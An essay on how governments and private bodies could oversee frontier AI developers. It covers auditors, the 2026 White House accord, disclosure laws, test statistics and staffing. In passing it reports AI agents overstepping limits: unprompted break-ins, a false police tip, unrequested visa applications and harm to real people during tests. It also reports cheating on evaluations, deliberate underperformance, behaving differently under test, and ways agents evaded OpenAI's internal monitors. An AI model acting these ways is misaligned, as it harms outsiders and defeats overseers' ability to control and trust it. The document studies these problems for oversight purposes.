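Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. If so, an AI regulator modeled on it would be too. The supervisor Thomas proposes would have to approve every rule, because American law does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy the courts.

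### Private verifiers in competition

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the goals and license private regulators. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the goals. The government would check the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

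Suppose the public goal is to keep AI from increasing the number of successful attacks on hospitals. The company's verifier decides whether six successes with the filters off threaten that goal. If it decides they do, it can delay the launch. The company may comply, then look for a more lenient verifier the following year.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on goals that a government can measure. This is feasible for driverless cars, which have accidents often enough to calculate an accident rate. It is harder for attacks on hospitals, because they have many causes, and for a disaster that happens only once, because earlier statistics give no warning of it.

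They also need verifiers to compete on quality. Credit-rating agencies are the standard counterexample, since sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many with top ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The threat of losing a licence should discourage lax verification, but officials can only make that threat if they can recognise a lax verifier, so the government still needs some experts of its own.

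### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask a government-authorised private body to certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. If the developer is certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models cannot sue it under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

The company in the imagined case could still launch on Monday. If it launched against the certifier's advice, it might lose its certificate. If a customer then used the model to help attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the company. The company's lawyers would weigh that risk against the cost of a delay.

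This works only if the company is afraid of being sued. The hospital would have to prove that the attacker used this model and that the company had been careless, which may be so hard that the protection is worth little to the company. But if lawsuits are a serious threat, the protection takes away something valuable. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, is what gives a developer's other duties consequences. Ball's exemption is narrower and would not cover a model that broke into the hospital without being told to, as some models did to other organisations in 2026.

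Ball would certify companies rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and companies last longer. A certifier could then examine a company's research practices and the models it never releases. It may also decide that one failed test does not outweigh a good record, and the hospital would have no say in that decision. Like Hadfield and Clark, Ball wants several private bodies to try different methods, which again creates the risk that developers will choose the easiest certifier. The proposal includes safeguards against this, with government oversight of the certifiers.

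### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In 2026 the United States adopted a looser arrangement than any of these. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The list includes no one from Microsoft or Amazon.

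The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls as well.
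4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk control in much the same way, but a public supervisor can also fine or close a bank. The Accord has no enforcer or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

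If the company in the imagined case were a signatory, its auditor would report the failed test to the board committee. The directors might well stop the launch, since they would not want to explain afterwards why they had ignored a written warning. But they would break no rule by letting it go ahead.

The six companies agreed to the Accord's first deadlines when they met the administration on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026)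 adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced in early October, negotiated these dates. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

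The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

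The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that the Force was concentrating on existing law, which may cover more than it seems to. A company that advertises an independent audit and lies about the result could be illegally deceiving its customers, although it is not illegal to miss a voluntary deadline.

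### What became of a FINRA for AI

In the summer, a proper self-regulatory organisation had seemed close. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for one, under which the industry would pay independent technical experts to review models, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration, with the SEC as supervisor, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

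Clayton's appointment looked like another step towards an AI version of FINRA, because the SEC oversees FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicted on 7 October that Clayton would let the six companies form such a body. It also warned that nobody would trust the companies if they alone defined safety and chose who judged it. The body would start with only six members, while FINRA has thousands. The article proposed adding hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as another class of member, with the right to take complaints to a government overseer.

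By early December the companies had dates for hiring auditors, but no self-regulatory organisation with binding powers. Faisal reports that the Force now communicates with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. The Forum could grow into such an organisation, but it would need much more than it has now. Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement and protect it from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy from companies that ignored its standards.

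### Do auditors tell the truth?

All of these arrangements are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because the industry has most of the information and offers regulators their best-paid next jobs. Large companies may also help write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the federal testing framework. Smaller developers feared the framework would favour the largest companies' closed models.

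Private auditors face a more direct temptation, because the company they judge can replace them. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually clear evidence of how much this matters in one industry. Factories there had to submit pollution audits to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) compared this system with a different one over two years.

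The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest on the old one. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Soon after the audits, engineers from independent institutions remeasured the same chimney or pipe at a fifth of the sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

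Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, when the true figure was 59%. They therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 factories that exceeded the limit, or nearly nine in ten.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters.

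The researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work all at the same time, so their main result does not show how much each change contributed. The trial also does not settle whether auditing should be public or private, because the auditors were private throughout.

### From chimneys to models

The lesson about how auditors are chosen is the easiest to apply to AI. The Accord resembles the old system in Gujarat because each company hires its own auditor, presumably pays the bill, and can hire another one the next year. Independence from the company's management is not much protection if the auditor wants the contract again. Paying auditors from a common fund and having an outside body assign them would remove most of the pressure to please the company.

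Randomly assigning auditors is less useful with so few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who lost one could expect others, whereas six AI developers offer only six contracts. Few organisations can audit a frontier model (METR, an independent evaluator, is one), and their staff often come from the developers or hope to work there. It may therefore be hard to find auditors who have the skill and no conflict of interest.

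A second measurement is also harder to interpret for AI than for a chimney, where an engineer can return and measure the same dust with the same instrument. In the imagined case, a second team might get two successes where the first got six because its requests were less inventive, not because the first team was dishonest. If auditors earned more for matching the second team, they might stick to simple tests that everyone agrees on and miss dangerous abilities that take ingenuity to find.

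Second checks can still catch plain misreporting. A government tester can rerun the same hundred requests on the same version of the model, or read the records to see whether the auditor left out failures. With six companies, testers could do this for every release instead of a fifth of them.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding legal pollution limits, so the worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report. If AI audits became more accurate but no regulator had the power to act on them, companies could ignore the findings.

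### What private bodies do better, and what only a state can do

Pay is a strong argument for private oversight. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress will ever let civil servants earn that. A private body can match it with money from the industry. It can also change a test as soon as the test becomes too easy, without going through federal rule-making. The Washington Examiner once published an attack on self-regulatory organisations as unaccountable private governments, but its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concluded that one might suit AI, which develops much faster than federal rules. The libertarian Cato Institute accepts that the risks are real, and thinks existing government bodies are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

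The best reply is that a government does not need ten thousand inspectors to examine five or six developers, and that Britain's institute recruits staff despite lower pay. Private auditors' expertise is also less valuable if they cannot risk offending their clients.

One argument for state oversight is that the state can force companies to act, which private auditors cannot do. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, as Thomas recounts. The department later lifted the controls after informal negotiations. Serious tests for biological weapons or cyber attacks also draw on classified knowledge, which the state holds. And the state has a better claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, because voters can remove a government but have no vote on who sits on an industry board. Lawfare,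 a site on law and national security, reported that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress.

The best reply, also from Fable 5, is that a government can misuse such a power, just as it can misuse informal requests to developers. Thomas prefers a private board partly because a president cannot dismiss its members.

These arguments are about different parts of the job, so one body does not have to do all of it. Private engineers can design and run the tests, where pay and speed matter most. A public body should assign the auditors, repeat some of their work and decide whether a model may go on sale. The law should require that body to publish its reasons and should allow appeals. The six companies could adopt part of this before 31 December by paying into a common fund and asking CAISSI to assign their auditors. They could do that without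 an Act of Congress, although a power to stop Monday's launch would require one.

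## How can overseers find out what a developer's systems do?

A public body needs to know what a model does before it can sensibly decide whether the model may go on sale, but the developer nearly always knows more. The developer's engineers watched the model during training and know which tests it failed, what it does on the company's own computers and how much it is helping to build its successor. Outsiders know what the company publishes and what they can learn by using the product. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it could not close it by publishing everything, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

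Overseers have four ways to learn more about what a developer's systems do. They can run their own tests. The law can require developers to disclose what they already know and to report quickly when something goes wrong. Employees can also tell outsiders what the company has withheld, if the law protects them from dismissal.

### What testers learn at each level of access

With the lowest level of access, a tester can only send requests to the model and read its replies, as a customer does. That is enough to prove a danger if, for example, the model writes a program that opens a hospital's patient records. A refusal is much less informative. The model may lack the ability, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. A persistent criminal might get past a learned refusal or a filter. For such reasons, Casper, Ezell and colleagues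 argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send queries.

Test results also depend on how much computing power testers let an agent use. AISI found that raising its usual limit changes which tasks an agent can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score can overstate an agent's ability.

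Testing a version of the model without safeguards removes some of the doubt about refusals. It shows roughly what a thief could do with the model's weights, or what a customer could do after defeating the filters. It doesn't show how hard the filters are to defeat, so testers also need the protected version. In the hospital network case, where the company objected that its filters had been off, testers would use the unprotected version to measure the model's ability and the protected version to measure the strength of the filters.

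The next level of access includes the model's internals and its training records. The internals are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and researchers can sometimes tell from them that it is using a concept it never mentions. Testers who are also allowed to train the model a little further can check whether this brings out an ability that ordinary requests did not. Training records show what the developer rewarded the model for and whether test questions had leaked into its training data, which would inflate its scores. Few people have the expertise to do this work, and the methods for interpreting internals are still immature. The internals also cannot show what people will do with the model once they have it.

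Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that these are probably the most capable and dangerous ones. They include models without guardrails, models deliberately made dangerous for research, and models with access to the company's training systems. Tests tied to a product launch don't cover them. To find out what these models do, an outsider needs logs of their actions, a list of their permissions, and conversations with the staff who work with them.

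Deeper testing can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people during a test, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times on realistic tasks and it never does anything dangerous. Call the chance of a dangerous failure on any one run *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

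(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail about 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but testers can't tell from these runs. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need three million clean runs.

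Tests can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs, but with a million uses a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

Even this arithmetic overstates what testing shows, because it assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred variations on each of ten tasks reveal less than a thousand different tasks. Attackers search for a request that works and then repeat it, rather than choosing requests at random. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case more runs of the same kind mostly show how they behave in tests. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, but a test that finds no problem will remain weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Records of real use, which the developer holds, would help a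 great deal.

### What the law makes developers report

California was the first American state to require such information from frontier developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days (McGuireWoods, 2025). According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, they must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its abilities, its limits, the results of risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part.

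The law sets no safety standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis written before the bill passed, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company with a poor method can comply by describing it accurately. The description is still useful because it is illegal to falsify it, and others can criticize a poor method once it has been disclosed.

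New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports. Signatories to the code also commit to giving the AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on sale. Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

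The three sets of rules differ most in how they treat incidents:

| Rules | Who receives the report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with a model, theft of its weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
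| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cyber security breaches | 5 days |
| | | Deaths | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

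SB 53 also covers models the public never sees. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, restricts these summaries to officials with a specific need to know.

The public learns little from the incident reports either. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a public records request, and that the copies for state legislators may omit anything a company claims is a trade secret. California may share the reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary of incidents, so almost a year into the law, outsiders have no official count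 of the reports the state has received.

Overseers still need expertise to judge what a company discloses. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was meant to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because it was small and staff are poor at judging such questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. An official without METR's background could easily have accepted the right conclusion for a bad reason, and would have had no warning if the same reasoning later led to a wrong one.

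### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described a group of such unintended actions on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month.

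They had good reason, because a more convincing tip could have led detectives to spend those two months investigating an innocent person. Only someone who knew where the tip came from could have told them to stop. Prompt reports also let other developers check whether their own agents are doing the same thing, and help officials spot a pattern before a serious case occurs.

The Philadelphia tip would probably not have triggered a report under any of the rules in the table, since nobody was hurt and no important system failed. Even if a rule had applied, its deadline would not have started until Anthropic noticed what its model had done, because all three rules count from when the developer learns of the incident. A company that rarely reads its agents' logs can therefore report an incident later than one that reads them every day. A better rule would also require developers to review the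 logs at fixed intervals, and would cover actions against outsiders that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Developers could send minor reports as monthly totals and report immediately only when someone outside the company has to act. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed a phone call regardless of what California's Office of Emergency Services needed. Monthly totals would address an objection developers might raise, that a company running thousands of agents will find many odd actions each week and would bury a small state office in trivial reports.

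A developer's account of an incident usually comes from the people with the most information and the most to lose. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on the questions an outside investigation of a system's behaviour should settle and the access it might need. In Britain there may be no account at all. *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules.

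### Employees as a source

Through the other three channels, overseers mostly learn what a developer agrees to show or must report by law. Employees can reveal that a report was incomplete, or that managers overruled the people who wrote it. Companies can make speaking out cost employees money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement.

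SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their complaint. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A training engineer who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, even though much that is dangerous in AI is legal.

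Since August 2026, an EU directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. Its protection is weaker for people who report dangers that break no rule. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, and the Commons committee found Britain's protections inadequate.

Whistleblowers are a limited source of information even where the law protects them well. Each sees only part of a company, may misunderstand what they see, and may have a grievance, so an overseer needs the power to demand documents to check their claims. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers in future, because when AI agents carry out an experiment that once took five engineers, fewer people could notice that something was wrong.

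### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of outside access so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data.

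Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

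METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but called that figure substantially uncertain. People were still in charge of the most important parts of model training. AI could not yet make major contributions there on its own, though staff described "signs of life". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now tested many more ideas.

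The access changed what outsiders believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz was less surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same. But a developer's claim that its products are transforming research can also be good advertising, so outsiders had reason to discount it until someone independent had looked at the data.

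METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

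The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not attribute the decision to METR, so outsiders can't tell how much the review contributed.

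METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, and also disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

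Readers saw far less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than it would have liked.

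There is some reason to trust METR's analysis, since METR disclosed its own conflict of interest and pointed out its client's reassuring wording, as a good auditor should. Still, other research groups cannot repeat the analysis, and METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### Overseeing development as well as release

METR found it useful to date each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, rather than from its launch. By launch, a model may have spent months writing code and running experiments for its successor. AISI raises the same problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. AISI says progress has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. It proposes to work with developers and other governments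 on new technical practices and controls, starting with the most urgent, and hopes these can later become formal standards.

Tests at OpenAI show why this is needed. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. In these runs a model practises tasks for reward, often with real software tools, and a test just before release would not show what it did in them. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also says it has fixed the flaws affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. AISI runs similar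 exercises against the internal monitors of frontier companies.

AISI stressed that it was not trying to impose requirements. That suits its position, since developers can withhold their models from it. Good practice is also so unsettled that a law written now might lock in the wrong details. The Commons committee was less patient and wanted the government to close the gaps in controls on training, containment and internal use, and to create a power to stop a dangerous deployment. Companies in a race have the least time for voluntary practices when their models are improving fastest, so some of what AISI works out will probably need to become law. An obvious first step is to make companies tell the government when they start using a new model internally, since this requires no agreement about how to test it.

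### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Developers have a serious objection to all this. An evaluator who learns why one company's training is so efficient knows something that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If AI is already improving faster than anyone can oversee it, publishing ways to speed it up makes the problem worse. There is a similar safety reason to withhold a test report that explains exactly how a model helped someone design a pathogen.

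Giving evaluators access also creates new places from which information can leak. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how technical access improves an audit but increases the security risk. The evaluator METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

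These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against showing it to a few people who can keep it confidential. Drug regulators read manufacturers' secret formulas, and bank examiners work inside the largest banks. Anthropic used the bank comparison when it announced in October that six METR researchers would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. In a Ukrainian article on the arrangement, Sizov (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The redaction rights for the acceleration study were much broader.

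Even when outsiders get confidential access, someone has to check whether the secrecy is justified. A company that decides for itself what counts as a trade secret can also hide embarrassing information. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work, reading the full text and assessing Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. A public body could do the same for every developer, without depending on an invitation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the unredacted acceleration study. That would put the evidence before elected officials, although they might not keep it secret.

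The conflict between secrecy and checking is partly an engineering problem. Researchers in technical AI governance are working on it, and on other tools that regulators need. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues mapped the field in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), from ways of assessing models to ways of verifying what a developer says about its data, computing power and software. Much of this work is unfinished. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that scientists still lack a stable consensus on many of the risks, and that developers' safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management methods.

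One of the field's simpler ideas for testing a model while keeping it secret is to run the auditor's program on the developer's own computers and release only the score. Another is to take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number but does not reveal the numbers themselves. If the fingerprints match, the model on sale is the same file as the model the auditor tested. Proving that the company uses that file to answer customers requires special hardware or an inspector on site.

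## Which skills do governments need, and can they get them?

Oversight bodies need several kinds of trained people, and so do the ministries, parliaments and courts that act on their findings. A computer can compare two fingerprints of a model in minutes, for example, but it takes a trained person to know what a match proves and what the company could still have changed around the model. Most of the tasks in the table come from the imagined case of the model that broke into a hospital's network six times in a hundred attempts.

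| Role | What they must be able to do | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Draw out what a model can do, and recognise a faulty test | Read the logs of the six break-ins to see whether the model cheated |
| Security engineer | Keep dangerous models and test results contained | Make sure the agent under test cannot reach a real hospital |
| Lawyer | Write rules around technical facts that will soon change | Define a "new model" so that a company cannot avoid a test by calling its model an update |
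| Inspector | Trace a company's claim back to its own records | Compare a month of agent logs with the incidents the company reported |
| Procurement officer | Buy AI without relying on the seller's word | Write a contract that lets the hospital test the product and change supplier |
| Legislator or adviser | Spot the claim that needs checking | Ask whether the filters were on when the model passed |
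| Judge | Decide which technical evidence is sound | Rule on a developer's appeal when two laboratories got different scores |

Evaluating a model takes much more than running a test and recording the score. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem or just tried every possible answer. They also have to experiment with the software around the model, because a poor set-up hides what the model can do.

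Governments also need support staff, who are easy to overlook. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office advertised for operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists and lawyers. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the operations staff will notice when a developer misses a deadline or contradicts itself, and the paralegals will keep the case files in order. Without them, a fine of several hundred million euros could fail in court because of a missing document.

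Evaluators and security engineers are the hardest for governments to hire, because AI developers want the same people. For most other roles, governments can hire people who already know their trade and teach them enough about AI.

### Legislators and judges

Members of parliament need to know what to ask about a test of a model, but they don't need to be able to run one. Suppose a company tells a hearing that its model completed 1,000 test runs without a dangerous failure. A well-briefed member will know that the model could still fail dangerously every day if it is used often enough, and will ask how often customers use it.

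The US Congress once had its own staff to advise it on technology, in the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995. Since 2016 a fellowship called TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. A fellow can explain a technical report to the member, but tends to leave soon after learning the legislative process. Government agencies also brief Congress, but the Institute for Progress found these briefings infrequent and sanitised, partly because the agencies have too few experts to give them.

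Judges weigh evidence about AI, and they and their clerks also use AI themselves. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. A short course on what chatbots get wrong might have prevented that, but it would not equip a judge to decide why one laboratory got six successful break-ins and another got two. American federal courts can appoint their own expert for such a question, so the judge doesn't have to choose between two witnesses paid by the parties. But that expert comes from the same small group that the oversight bodies are trying to hire from.

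### Pay, speed and numbers

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was advertising for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models. The jobs, on its Misuse Red Team, paid between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top rate, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubled the base salary of £74,605. Even the top rate was about a fifth of the $1 million a year that Thomas says a good AI engineer earns.

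The American government pays no less than AISI. The Institute for Progress puts the top of the ordinary federal scale at $195,200, almost exactly what £145,000 was worth in late 2025, and special rules allow more for senior researchers. An engineer in San Francisco gives up more by taking such a salary than one in London, but AISI clearly didn't outbid its American counterpart. The EU's AI Office pays the least. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that its recent adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay very little tax.

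Governments can also lose candidates by hiring slowly. AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The EU's AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Its latest round isn't much quicker, as applicants for posts in 2027 had to express interest by 8 September 2026. They must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general test for EU staff. The first contract lasts one year.

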